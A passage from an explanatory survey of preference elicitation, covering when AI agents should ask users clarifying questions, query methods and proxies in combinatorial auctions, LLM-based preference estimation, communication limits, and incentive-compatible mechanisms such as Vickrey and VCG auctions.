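| "Do you read or watch films on flights?" (equally likely) | 1 bit | $0 | $0 |
| "Is an hour worth more than $10 to you?" | 0.92 bits | $20 | $120 |
| "Is the 14th definitely the right date?" | 0.08 bits | $10 | $1,000 |

An agent that maximised information gain would ask about films, unless its designer had told it to count only uncertainty that affects the booking. One that maximised expected value would ask about the hour, and one that minimised the largest regret would ask about the date.

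For a single booking, expected value is the natural choice if the agent's probabilities are sound. If they are not, the agent may skip a question about something more likely than it estimated. Minimax regret protects against that, but an agent that used it strictly would keep asking about unlikely bad outcomes long after most users had lost patience.

Information gain makes more sense when the agent will reuse what it learns. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which studies people's values about who should receive donor hearts, points out that a guarantee of low regret for one set of policies does not generally carry over to another set, whereas a close estimate of a person's values does. For example, knowing that an hour is worth more than $10 won't help the agent decide whether to book a later direct flight that costs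 $240 more. If the person flies every week, it may be worth asking all five questions about the value of an hour.

### Asking first or acting first

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the expected-value rule to language models. Its system, REVOIR, has a model write several guesses about what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. The model then proposes questions, predicts how a user with each set of wishes would answer, and estimates how good its next action would be after each answer. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement over acting immediately outweighs the burden of reading and answering it.

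The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions against two other versions, one that used information gain and one that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini, both were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a second test, an agent had to cook meals for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples from other users, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. Without the examples, REVOIR did about as well as an agent that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. Language models played the users in both tests.

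An agent can also learn by acting and letting the user correct it. Suppose a question costs the user 50 cents' worth of attention and cancelling a wrong booking costs them $1. If the agent books the direct flight, it will be wrong one time in three, so acting first costs 33 cents on average, less than asking. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct the system's answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall, while the other methods they tested asked more.

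Acting first and letting the user correct mistakes works only if the user notices them and explains them. In the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, an agent plans things like delivery routes and staff rotas for an operator who knows facts missing from the records. When 19 people played the operator and the agent proposed a wrong plan, in 43% of their replies they rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact needed to fix it. An ordinary simulated operator held back the fact in only 7% of its replies. Tests with simulated users may therefore make acting first look better than it is.

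Tang and colleagues then built a simulated operator that behaved more like these people and used it to test four recent models on 43 tasks. They scored every missing fact by minimax regret and paired many of the facts that mattered with a similar one that did not. In one task, the agent needed to know that the first vehicle had to be back by 10:00, but a 10:40 deadline for the second vehicle did not change the best plan.

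The models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of their harmless counterparts, so they barely distinguished between the two. On the larger tasks, they did not favour the important facts at all. Even the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, began with an unworkable plan on 58% of the tasks. When the models had all the facts from the start, their plans were unworkable on 5–28% of tasks, depending on the model. The models therefore had more trouble choosing what to ask than using the answers.

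Deciding what to ask and when to stop is hard partly because the value of a fact depends on what else the agent knows. In the same vehicle task, a rule that no ride may last longer than 25 minutes made no difference to an agent that knew only the records, but it changed the best plan once the agent knew the other missing facts. An agent that looks only one question ahead, as REVOIR does, can stop too early in such cases, because it may find no single question worth asking even when asking two would be worthwhile.

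### Learning from people with similar tastes

An agent with a new user has no bookings or earlier answers to work from, but it may know how preferences tend to go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Pep, a system that first learns these patterns from other people's complete preference profiles. When a new user answers a question, Pep updates its estimate of all their preferences, including ones it has not asked about. For example, a user who wants a casual tone probably also likes humour and everyday examples, while one who rejects it may want formal definitions.

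Bose and colleagues tested Pep on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions. A user could have preferences on 20 to 30 points, such as how much detail to include, but usually cared about only two to four. Pep asked five questions and passed its estimate of the user's preferences to a language model, which wrote the response. A score of 0% meant a response written without knowing anything about the user, and 100% meant one written with their full profile. Pep averaged 80.8%, while a language model trained by reinforcement learning to improve the quality of the final response averaged 68.5%. Pep also needed three to five times fewer interactions.

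According to Bose and colleagues, a single reward at the end makes it hard for a model to learn which of its questions helped. On the mathematical problems, the trained model asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers. When two users gave different answers, Pep chose different next questions for them 39–62% of the time across the four subjects, compared with 0–28% for the trained model.

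The results are weaker evidence for asking than they first appear. A method that asked no questions and assumed everyone had average preferences scored about 75.5% across the four subjects, also beating the trained model. Pep's five questions added only about five points. Choosing them carefully instead of at random saved about one question per conversation. Most of Pep's advantage came from using correlations between preferences. Its users were also simulated, and it picked its questions from a ready-made list of points to ask about, which a travel agent program would not always have.

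Averages work worst for people who are unlike everyone else. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this with two groups whose tastes are opposite. A user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences, and each has a small chance of departing from the taste of the user's group. The system can ask about $k$ of them and has to guess the rest. If it gets $B$ of them wrong, the user's utility is

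$$U = n - k - B,$$

so one question costs the user as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose a planner has to choose ten holiday activities for a user. Nine users in ten belong to the group that likes expensive ones, and any single preference has a 10% chance of going against the user's own group. If the planner asks nothing and always guesses expensive, it scores an average of 9 for majority users and 1 for minority users, or 8.2 overall.

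If the planner asks about one activity and the user prefers the cheap version, the user is equally likely to be in the minority or to be a majority user with one unusual taste. The planner can therefore guess cheap for the rest without lowering the average, and both groups then score about 7.4. Asking the question greatly improves the minority's score but lowers the overall average, so a planner that maximised the average would not ask it. Park and colleagues prove that in some cases no amount of consistency within the groups makes a question worthwhile by that standard.

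They then had the planner weigh inequality between users as well as the average. They tested this on 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and deducting 0.3 of a correct guess for each question. The best number of questions was four when the planner weighed only the average, and rose to nine and then ten as it gave inequality more weight. With ten questions, the planner has everyone's tastes and all users do equally well, but their average is lower than with four.

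In the theoretical model, the best number of questions rises and then falls as the planner's concern for inequality grows. A planner concerned only with the worst-off user asks nothing, because someone may still have the opposite of every taste the planner guesses, and questions only add to that person's burden. This result partly reflects the heavy burden the model assigns to each question. Park and colleagues also assume that questions burden everyone equally, and the sushi test used existing rankings rather than conversations.

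### Preferences that appear during the task

All of these methods assume that the user already has an answer when the agent asks. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios in which that is not always true. Some preferences are fixed but unstated, and some are flexible. Others cannot be satisfied, so the agent has to discover this and negotiate a substitute. A fourth type of preference arises only when the agent mentions something. For example, a traveller may not think about checked luggage until they see a fare that includes it.

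A language model played the users, and five models released in 2024 and 2025 acted as agents. The strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in 26–29% of the shopping tasks and 19–21% of the travel tasks, depending on its instructions. It averaged at least 0.8 out of 1 on fixed, unstated preferences. It did worse on preferences that appeared during the task, scoring about 0.22 in shopping and about 0.65 in travel. In travel, it scored slightly lower still on preferences it could not satisfy as stated.

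Telling the models to consider their uncertainty before each step did not reliably help. Llama 3.1, the weakest model, asked so many questions that it completed only 23% of the travel tasks, down from 96%. Newer models may do better, but they still cannot ask a user directly about a wish the user has not formed. The agent has to show the user something that might prompt that wish. In the flight case, it could show the two flights with their baggage allowances, arrival times and cancellation terms. Comparing them takes the user longer than saying what an hour is worth to them, but they may notice something the agent would not have asked about.

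### When users stop thinking about the questions

The strongest practical argument for asking less is that people tire of questions and stop considering their answers. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, argue that constant questions annoy people and lead them to accept the default settings automatically. They cite a study of cookie banners, the website notices that ask permission to track visitors, which found that people ignored the banners 70% of the time and clicked on them for privacy reasons only 10% of the time. They propose predicting a user's preferences from those of similar users, and asking only when the prediction is uncertain or the subject is sensitive.

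The value of information falls when users answer without thinking. Suppose half of all users say yes to the question about $10 without reading it. The agent then books the direct flight for these users, as it would have without asking, so the question is worth $10 instead of $20. An earlier question can also make users less attentive. If a pointless question about films makes a user half as likely to read the next one, it costs them $10 and takes time to answer. An agent should therefore start with its most valuable question.

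Asking too little can also annoy people. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent with penalties for questions that simulated users could not answer or could answer only with a lot of effort. It learned to ask more often when instructions were vague and rarely when they were precise. The researchers then had 33 people with programming experience work with this agent or one of two others. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, and people said the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases. They often complained that the other agents asked too few.

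The same people found that the trained agent took more effort to work with, and some criticised it for asking too many questions or generic ones. It was trained on a simulated user's estimates of how hard each question was to answer, and Sun and colleagues think these estimates missed some of the effort real people needed. An agent can improve on such estimates by watching how its own user responds. If someone starts answering within a second, or accepts every suggestion, the agent should trust the answers less and save its remaining questions for decisions that are hard to reverse.

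## Keeping the number of questions down when options combine

Even a patient user cannot consider every option when choosing a combination of goods. Six goods make 64 bundles, counting the empty one, and 20 goods make 1,048,576. A user who valued one bundle every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need four months to value every bundle of 20 goods.

An agent could avoid this by asking about each good separately if the values simply added up, but often they don't. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of shoes. A left shoe and a right shoe are worth a reasonable amount together but very little apart. A second pair may be worth less than the first to somebody who needs only one pair.

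Researchers have mostly studied this problem in combinatorial auctions, where people bid on bundles. The usual aim is an efficient allocation, the division of goods that gives bidders the highest total value. Blum and colleagues point out that an auction with two bidders can also represent a single shopper. One bidder is the shopper, and the other is a marketplace that offers discounts and package deals.

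### Value queries and demand queries

Most elicitation methods for bundles use two types of question. In a value query, people say how much a particular bundle is worth to them. In a demand query, they are given prices and choose the bundle they would take.

Demand queries can replace many value queries. Suppose two people are dividing 20 goods, and the first values each good separately. The auctioneer can ask the first person for 20 values, show them to the second person as prices, and ask what they would buy. The second person will choose the bundle whose value to them most exceeds what the first person loses by giving it up, so it is efficient to give them that bundle and leave the rest to the first person. This takes 21 queries, but the last one may be hard to answer because the second person has to find the best of about a million bundles.

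Blum and colleagues connect elicitation to exact learning, a branch of computer science in which a program identifies an unknown function by asking questions about it. In an auction, each bidder's function gives the value that bidder places on any bundle. A program that learns every bidder's function exactly can compute an efficient allocation, so elicitation never needs more questions than exact learning.

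It can need far fewer. Suppose there are 16 goods, and any bundle of a certain size or larger satisfies a bidder, except for one bundle of exactly the minimum size. Identifying the exception can take at least 11,440 value queries. If two bidders both have preferences of this kind, the auctioneer can find an efficient allocation with eight:

1. Five queries establish the minimum size for the first bidder.
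2. Two more are enough to be sure of two bundles of that size that satisfy the first bidder, since at most one bundle of that size fails.
3. The last query asks the second bidder about the goods left over from one of these bundles. If those do not satisfy the second bidder, giving the first bidder the other bundle is the best anyone can do.

An agent that uses only value queries can also take a very long time to find an important bundle. For example, a buyer choosing from 20 pairs of shoes might be happy with any pair, but also with one particular set of 20 single shoes, one from each pair. There are more than a million ways to take one shoe from each pair, and a value query about a wrong set reveals only that it is wrong. It would be much quicker if the buyer could point to the missing bundle.

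In exact learning, a program checks its guess with an equivalence query. It presents the whole guess, and a teacher either confirms it or gives an example where it is wrong. No user could check a guess about a million bundles line by line, but Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, showed that a demand query can replace the equivalence query. If the prices reflect what the program believes about the user, and the user wants a different bundle at those prices than the program predicted, then the program's beliefs are wrong somewhere.

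### Trimming a bundle to its essentials

The method that Lahaie and Parkes derived from this idea works through a proxy, which questions the user and bids for them. The proxy keeps a list of bundles that matter to the user, with a value for each. It values any other bundle at the most valuable listed bundle inside it:

$$v(S) = \max_{B \subseteq S} w(B),$$

where $B$ ranges over the listed bundles and $w(B)$ is the value next to each. Economists call such a list an XOR bid. It can represent any user for whom extra goods never do harm.

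Suppose an auction offers a lamp base (a), its shade (b), a torch (c) and a vase (d). Rosa wants one light to read by. The base and shade are worth $10 to her together and nothing apart, and the torch is worth $6. Owning both lights would be worth no more than $10 to her, and she has no use for the vase. Her proxy starts with an empty list and has none of this information.

| Query | Question | Rosa's answer | Result |
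|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demand: is she content with nothing when every bundle is free? | No, she would take {a, b, c} | The proxy starts to trim {a, b, c} |
| 2 | Value of {a, b, c} | $10 | This is the value to preserve |
| 3 | Value of {b, c} | $6 | Keep a |
| 4 | Value of {a, c} | $6 | Keep b |
| 5 | Value of {a, b} | $10 | Drop c and list {a, b} at $10 |
| 6 | Demand: is she content with {a, b} when any bundle containing both costs $10 and the rest are free? | No, she would take {c, d} | The proxy starts to trim {c, d} |
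| 7 | Value of {c, d} | $6 | This is the value to preserve |
| 8 | Value of {d} | $0 | Keep c |
| 9 | Value of {c} | $6 | Drop d and list {c} at $6 |
| 10 | Demand: is she content with {a, b} when any bundle containing both costs $10, other bundles containing c cost $6, and the rest are free? | Yes | The list is complete |

Rosa values the torch, but the proxy drops it at query 5 because it adds nothing once she has the lamp. The torch comes up again at query 6 because the proxy has not yet listed it, so it is still free. In a demand query of this type, Rosa only has to name a bundle she likes better than the one on offer, which is easier than finding the best bundle.

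A trimmed bundle loses value if any good is removed, so it must be one of the bundles that matter to the user. Lahaie and Parkes prove that it is also always new to the list. If $k$ bundles matter and there are $n$ goods, the proxy needs at most $k$ demand queries to find them all, plus one that the user answers with "yes". Trimming takes at most $kn$ value queries, one per good for each bundle, though asking for the value of the starting bundle can add one more each time. With 20 goods, a user who cared about two bundles would face about 40 value queries instead of a million.

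The number of queries depends on how long a list of bundles is needed to describe the user's preferences. A traveller who valued ten optional extras independently would need a list of 1,023 bundles. For such people, Lahaie and Parkes give another method, which describes the value of a bundle as a sum, with one number for each good and further numbers for combinations that matter. The traveller would then need only ten numbers. Wharton's course ratings, with their extra points for pairs of courses, take this form. But someone who wanted exactly one of the ten extras, and didn't mind which, would need 1,023 numbers in a sum and only ten entries in a list.

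A good guarantee about the number of questions can still allow far too many. For the traveller with ten independent extras, the limit that Lahaie and Parkes give for the second method works out at 6,565 value queries, several times the number of bundles. With 20 extras, the limit is 92,230, about a tenth of the number of bundles. Such guarantees show that the number of questions grows much more slowly than the number of bundles, which is more useful for a computer than for a person answering the questions.

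### Stopping once the prices fit

An auctioneer often doesn't need a complete list of what each bundle is worth to each bidder. In an example from Blum and colleagues, a collector would pay $100 for a full set of items but no more than $50 for an incomplete one, while a rival would pay at most $50 for anything. No division can be worth more than $100 in total, so the auctioneer can give the collector the whole set without asking what the smaller bundles are worth.

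Prices give the auctioneer a general test for when to stop. In Lahaie and Parkes's auction, each bidder can face different prices, and the price of a bundle need not be the sum of the prices of its parts. The auctioneer computes the best allocation according to the proxies' current lists, finds prices that fit it, and asks whether each bidder is content. The prices support the allocation if two conditions hold. Bidder $i$ must gain at least as much from their own bundle $S_i$ as from any alternative $S'_i$:

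$$v_i(S_i) - p_i(S_i) \ge v_i(S'_i) - p_i(S'_i).$$

The allocation must also bring in at least as much money at those prices as any other:

$$\sum_i p_i(S_i) \ge \sum_i p_i(S'_i).$$

If we sum the first condition over all the bidders and add the second, the prices cancel. This leaves $\sum_i v_i(S_i) \ge \sum_i v_i(S'_i)$, so no other allocation has a higher total value. The auctioneer can check the second condition without asking the bidders, so the auction can end as soon as every bidder says "yes".

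Suppose Rosa is bidding against Tom, who wants only the torch and values it at $9. After one round of trimming, the proxies have recorded that Rosa values the lamp at $10 and Tom values the torch at $9. The auctioneer proposes giving Rosa the lamp and Tom the torch, with every price at zero. Both are content, so the auction ends without Rosa having to reveal that she would have paid $6 for the torch. She has answered six queries instead of ten.

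The choice of prices affects how early this happens. Zero prices are the lowest that support this allocation. At the highest, the lamp would cost Rosa $10 while the torch was still free to her. She would ask for the torch, and her proxy would have to go through the remaining queries. Lahaie and Parkes suspected that lower prices generally reveal less about the bidders, but left the question open. These prices are used to test the allocation, and the auctioneer can set the final payments differently to give bidders a reason to be honest.

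In a real auction, a bidder may have to say "yes" several times, because the proposed allocation can change whenever another bidder's list changes. Confirming an offer is much easier than valuing a bundle, but an agent that contacted its user in every round would still interrupt them often.

### Why some preferences need too many questions

No method can keep the number of questions small for every set of preferences. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that if a procedure is guaranteed to find an efficient allocation, anyone who sees all its messages can also work out prices that support that allocation, even if nobody mentioned money. Lahaie and Parkes explain that these prices can contain as much information as the bidders' complete valuations. With general preferences, communication therefore grows exponentially with the number of goods in the worst case.

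A set of artificial cases shows why. Suppose two people are dividing 20 goods. Each of them values any bundle of nine or fewer goods at $0 and any bundle of 11 or more at $1. The first person values each of the 184,756 bundles of exactly ten goods at either $0 or $1, with no pattern. There is one case for each possible set of these values, and in each case the second person values a bundle of ten at $1 exactly when the first person values the other ten goods at $0. Every division of the 20 goods between them is then worth $1 in total.

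Suppose Uma and Vic are two possible first people with different values, and each would have the same exchange of messages with their own mirror image. What people say depends only on their own values and what they have heard so far, so the exchange and the resulting division would also be the same if Uma faced Vic's mirror image, or Vic faced Uma's. But Uma and Vic disagree about at least one bundle of ten. Say Uma wants it and Vic does not. Then Uma can get $1 and Vic's mirror image can get $1, for a total of $2. Any division that achieves this would give nothing to the other pair, Vic and Uma's mirror image, who could have had $1 between them. No single division is right for both pairs, so the exchanges cannot have been identical.

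Each possible first person therefore needs a different exchange. There are $2^{184{,}756}$ possible first people, so telling them apart takes at least 184,756 yes-or-no signals in the worst case. For six goods, the same argument gives a minimum of only 20 signals.

Real preferences usually have some pattern, and a designer who knows what it is can do much better.

| What the designer knows | Enough questions to find an efficient allocation |
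|---|---|
| One of two bidders values each good separately | $n$ value queries and one demand query |
| At most $k$ bundles matter to each bidder | At most $k$ refused offers and about $kn$ value queries per bidder |
| Two bidders each want only very small bundles | A number of value queries that grows like a power of $n$ |
| A price for each good is enough to support an efficient allocation | A number of queries that grows like a power of $n$ |
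| Nothing | A number that can grow exponentially with $n$ |

Small bundles are easy because the auctioneer can find a good division by luck. Suppose there are 16 goods, and the best allocation gives each of two bidders a bundle of four that they want. If the auctioneer assigns every good by tossing a coin, the chance that all eight of these goods go to the right bidders is 1 in 256. Asking both bidders about a few hundred random divisions will probably find the best one. Blum and colleagues also show how to choose the divisions systematically, without relying on luck.

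A price for each good is enough if, for example, raising the price of one good never makes anyone want less of another. This can be true of two rival flights, but not of a flight and the hotel at its destination. When goods belong together, prices for whole bundles can make an enormous difference. Blum and colleagues prove this with a grid of goods, say 20 by 20. One bidder is happy with any full row and the other with any full column. Every row crosses every column, so they cannot both be happy. Suppose a coin toss then labels each good heads or tails, and the first bidder would also be happy with all the heads and the second with all the tails.

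Giving them those two sets satisfies both, but an auctioneer who used only value queries would need more than 500,000 on average to find this out. The number of queries can still grow exponentially if the auctioneer uses demand queries with a price for each good. The set of heads contains about half of all the goods, so it nearly always costs more than some row, and the first bidder has no reason to ask for it. If the auctioneer can price whole bundles, it can charge full value for the rows and nothing for the set of heads, and the bidder will then ask for that set. Lahaie and Parkes's method needs about 8,400 value queries per bidder, because only 21 bundles matter to each bidder.

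According to Blum and colleagues, finding even an approximately efficient allocation can take exponential communication. Only a rough approximation is easy. If the auctioneer asks each of two bidders what the whole lot is worth and gives everything to the one who names the higher value, the result is worth at least half the maximum. With ten bidders, this method guarantees only a tenth. These are worst cases, though, and Blum and colleagues also cite experiments in which elicitation took far fewer questions than bidding on every bundle.

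### Letting a language model fill in the values

Lahaie and Parkes's proxy starts each auction with no information about the goods. It has to learn through its questions that a lamp base needs a shade, which a language model could probably infer from their names. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tests how many questions such inferences can save.

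Huang and colleagues ran nine auctions with three bidders each. Each auction offered six goods, which were electronic devices, preserves, or scooters and bicycles. A language model, GPT-4o mini, played all 27 bidders and also ran the new proxies. They then compared how many times each type of proxy had to interact with its bidder before the allocation reached 75% of the best possible total value.

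| Proxy | Interactions to reach 75% |
|---|---|
| Lahaie and Parkes's method | 10 |
| The model chooses which value and demand queries to ask | About 10 |
| The model also estimates the values of bundles it has not asked about | 4 |
| The model also asks one open question at the start | 2 |

The auctioneer needed fewer questions because the model's estimates gave it a value for all 64 bundles after a few answers, and because the open question gave the model more to base those estimates on. An answer such as "I already have headphones and want something to draw on" gives a proxy information about dozens of bundles. Letting the model choose the questions barely reduced the number needed.

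Estimates can harm the user in ways that Lahaie and Parkes's list cannot. If the proxy overestimates a bundle's value, the user may have to pay more than it is worth to them, or the proxy may raise the price of another bundle they would have preferred, so that they lose it. Huang and colleagues therefore had the proxy bid only 75% of each estimate. If the model estimated that a tablet and pencil were worth $400 to a bidder, the proxy would bid $300. This protects the bidder as long as the estimate is no more than a third too high.

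A method that quickly reaches 75% of the possible value still misses the other quarter. To capture the rest, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that uses the model for the first ten rounds and then switches to Lahaie and Parkes's method. After the switch, the proxy cuts its remaining estimates by 5% each round, so they halve in about 14 rounds and eventually stop affecting the result, while the list of confirmed bundles keeps growing. The hybrid initially improved as quickly as the best language-model proxy, and it eventually reached the best possible allocation. It took about ten rounds longer than the older method to learn a bidder's values exactly, because the model had asked some inefficient questions. An agent whose user is likely to stop early should accept this delay, since the user would probably not reach the end with either method.

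The number of interactions does not fully measure the user's effort. Huang and colleagues count an open question as one interaction, although answering it may take several minutes and confirming an offer takes seconds. They also assume in their experiment that bidders are honest, and note that with free text it is hard even to define a profitable lie.

The simulated bidders were probably easier to understand than real people. For each one, the model wrote a description of a person's tastes, added dollar values for some bundles, and explained how the person would value the others. It worked out a value for every bundle in advance, so each bidder's answers to value and demand queries were perfectly consistent. The students in Budish and Kessler's experiment were much less consistent.

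Using the same model to play the bidders and run the proxies may also have helped, because both would reason similarly about what goods are worth. Huang and colleagues checked that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the bundles broadly similar values when given the same descriptions. The values are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model, but two language models may still resemble each other more than either resembles a person with a budget and only a vague idea of what they want.

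### One description and 300 comparisons

Course assignment has even more bundles but doesn't use real money. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on Wharton's course-rating mechanism. An earlier system had improved on the ratings by asking each student to choose between pairs of schedules. The paper replaces these questions with one paragraph in which the student describes what they want. A language model reads the paragraph and answers about 300 comparisons on the student's behalf. A neural network then learns the student's values from the ratings and these answers.

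In simulations, the resulting schedules were worth 19.3% more to students on average than the ones they would have got from their ratings alone. Students only had to write a paragraph, and the language model used it to answer the comparisons for them, getting more than a quarter wrong. The earlier system, which had students answer 20 comparisons themselves, gained 14.2%.

A model this unreliable can help because the neural network learns from the overall pattern of its answers. Soumalias and colleagues trained the network with a method that gives less weight to answers that conflict strongly with the rest. They prove that a student's true values still fit the answers best if the model is right more than half the time. With an ordinary training method, the gain was only 8.3%. They also replaced the model with random errors to see how accurate its answers had to be:

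| Comparisons answered correctly | Change in the value of the student's schedule |
|---|---|
| 55% | −14% |
| 60% | +4% |
| 65% | +18% |
| 70% | +27% |

In practice, a model that gets slightly more than half of the comparisons right is not accurate enough, because its errors can outweigh what the student's own ratings got right. The real model answered about 72% correctly but gained less than answers that were 70% correct with random errors, probably because its own errors were not random. A model that misreads "I'd like Fridays off" will make the same mistake in every comparison involving a Friday class, so further comparisons will not correct it.

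The model also had to reason in steps. It answered 72% of comparisons correctly when it first listed the courses in each schedule and checked them against the student's preferences, but only 60% when it answered directly. With direct answers, the improvement in schedules was no longer statistically significant. In a small trial, a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, got more than 80% right before the researchers stopped because of its cost. Newer models would probably do better.

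Much of the gain came from correcting students' mistakes. The simulated students made errors in their ratings about as often as the real ones in Budish and Kessler's experiment. When Soumalias and colleagues made errors about half as common and much less severe, the gain fell to 4% and was not statistically significant. The simulation also gave every course unlimited places, so it tested how well the system learned what students wanted without competition for popular courses.

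Its most favourable assumption is about the students' paragraphs, which a language model wrote from complete numerical records of their values, including which courses went well together. A real student would have to remember all this and put it into words, which Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment suggests is hard. A real student might not mention the two courses that overlap, and the language model's answers would then be guesses in every comparison where the overlap mattered.

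### Tests with people

*AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025) tested written descriptions with 781 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants described the kinds of task they liked, as if advising a friend who would choose for them. They earned a bonus if the description matched how they then ranked 50 tasks, such as planning routes on a map or answering a survey about technology. A language model used each description to give every task a numerical value.

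The rankings showed why people might want such help. Participants arranged their favourites and left most of the other tasks in the random order they first appeared in. Business school students did much the same when ranking 31 projects for a course, even though the result determined what they would work on all semester. The model's values agreed more closely with the rankings of people who put more effort into them, so some of the apparent errors in the model's values were probably errors in the rankings.

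Because the rankings were unreliable, Rusak and colleagues also let people judge the results. They simulated markets in which each task could go to only one person, and assigned tasks in three ways:

- People took turns in random order, and each got the highest task still available on their own ranking.
- Everyone received an equal budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting each task, and the model's values determined how they spent it.
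- Each person applied for a single task, and a random draw decided who got it if several people applied.

Two days later, 704 of the participants came back and picked their favourite from the tasks they had been assigned, without knowing which method had assigned each one. In markets where people wanted different things, they tended to prefer the task they had applied for, but where many wanted the same tasks, they favoured the results of the other two methods.

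This is good evidence that a short description can give a model enough information to produce assignments people like. It doesn't show that the model's values are better than people's own rankings, since the method based on rankings also did well in crowded markets. The methods also differed in both the information they used and the rule for assigning tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The application method was at a further disadvantage in crowded markets, because people who lost the draw had no task from that method to pick.

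Participants chose single tasks, so the experiment doesn't test what makes bundles hard, which is that one item can affect the value of another. Someone can say they like puzzles without considering whether having one puzzle changes the value of the next. Huang and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with human bidders as a next step for their own proxies.

*Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model to estimate a user's trade-offs, such as how much they would pay for a feature, before it has much information about them. A statistical method then updates these estimates as the user makes choices. Across seven datasets, this approach predicted choices better at the start than assuming nothing did, and helped about as much as survey data from 6 to 40 other people. Most of the benefit came from the model's information about the type of decision, and less from its information about the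 individual.

These choices did not involve bundles, but a bidding proxy probably relies on similar knowledge. A language model can guess that Rosa has no use for a lamp base without its shade, because almost nobody does. It has much less basis for guessing that she would accept a torch instead, or that the torch would be worth $6 to her, so her proxy should focus its questions there. The proxy cannot rely on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty to decide when to ask. In *Agentic-Priors*, the model's stated range of uncertainty was far too narrow, so a proxy that trusted it would stop asking too soon.

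## Making honest answers safe when they are given bit by bit

Rosa has no reason to mislead her own proxy about what a lamp is worth to her unless the proxy passes her answer to an auctioneer who uses it to set her price. If the lamp is worth $10 to her and she has to pay whatever value the proxy reports, she does better by saying $3, as long as she still wins the lamp.

People can also gain from lying when nobody pays for anything, if someone weighs their answers against other people's. Suppose three friends are renting a holiday flat and would ideally spend $100, $150 and $260 a night. If they agree to spend the average of the figures they name, honesty leads to $170, and the friend who prefers $100 can lower this to $150 by claiming $40. If they agree to spend the middle figure instead, honesty leads to $150, and the same friend can change the result only by naming more than $150, which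 would move it further from $100.

*Aggregation*, a chapter of Stanford's textbook on learning from human preferences, presents rules like this as a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to the theorem, if a voting rule has three or more possible results and people may rank them in any order, someone will sometimes gain by lying, unless one person always decides. Choosing the middle figure avoids this because each friend prefers figures closer to their own. When people can pay, a designer can also use payments to make honesty safe.

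### Paying a price that others set

Suppose an airline auctions one seat with extra legroom, which is worth $10 to Nora, $7 to Omar and $4 to Pia. Each submits a sealed bid. If the winner pays their own bid, Nora should bid just over $7, but she does not know how much the seat is worth to Omar. If she bids too low, Omar gets the seat even though he values it less.

In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three are honest, Nora wins, pays $7 and gains $3. Let $v$ be what the seat is worth to a bidder, $b$ their bid and $p$ the highest bid from anyone else. The bidder gains $v - p$ if $b$ is above $p$, and nothing if it is below. Their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. They want to win only when $v$ is above $p$, and bidding $v$ ensures this even though they do not know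 $p$.

Trying other bids confirms this. If Nora bids $12, nothing changes unless someone else bids between $10 and $12, and then she pays more than the seat is worth to her. If she bids $8, she still wins and pays $7. If she bids $6, Omar wins and she loses her $3 gain. Omar cannot gain by lying either, because he would have to bid more than $10 to win and would then pay $10 for a seat worth $7 to him. The auction is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, meaning honesty is best for each bidder whatever the others want and however they behave.

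The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism extends this idea to any decision that affects several people, including how to divide bundles of goods. It chooses the outcome $x^*$ with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss that their presence causes the others. Person $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*).$$

The first term is the most value the others could have had without person $i$, and the second is the value they actually get. In the auction for one seat, the others could have had $7 without Nora and get nothing with her, so she pays $7. Suppose instead that the airline has two adjacent seats. A couple values the pair at $12 but has no use for a single seat, while Omar values one seat at $7 and Pia values one at $4. The couple gets both seats because $12 is more than Omar's and Pia's combined $11, and the couple pays $11.

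Honesty is best here because each person's gain, after the payment, equals the total value to everyone minus the first term. Nothing that person $i$ says can change the first term, so $i$ wants the total to be as high as possible. The mechanism looks for exactly that outcome, but it can find it only if $i$ is honest. (Working out the payments can take extra questions, since the auctioneer must establish what would have happened without each winner.)

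### What a rising price leaves unsaid

The airline can also reach the second-price result in steps. It starts at a low price and raises it a dollar at a time. Each passenger stays in until the price reaches what the seat is worth to them. Pia leaves at $4 and Omar at $7. The auction then stops, and Nora gets the seat for $7.

| | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| What the airline learns about Nora | The seat is worth $10 to her | It is worth more than $7 to her |
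| What it learns about Omar | $7 | $7 |
| What it learns about Pia | $4 | $4 |
| What Nora learns | The second-highest value is $7 | The same |
| What Omar and Pia each learn | Someone values the seat more than they do | The same |

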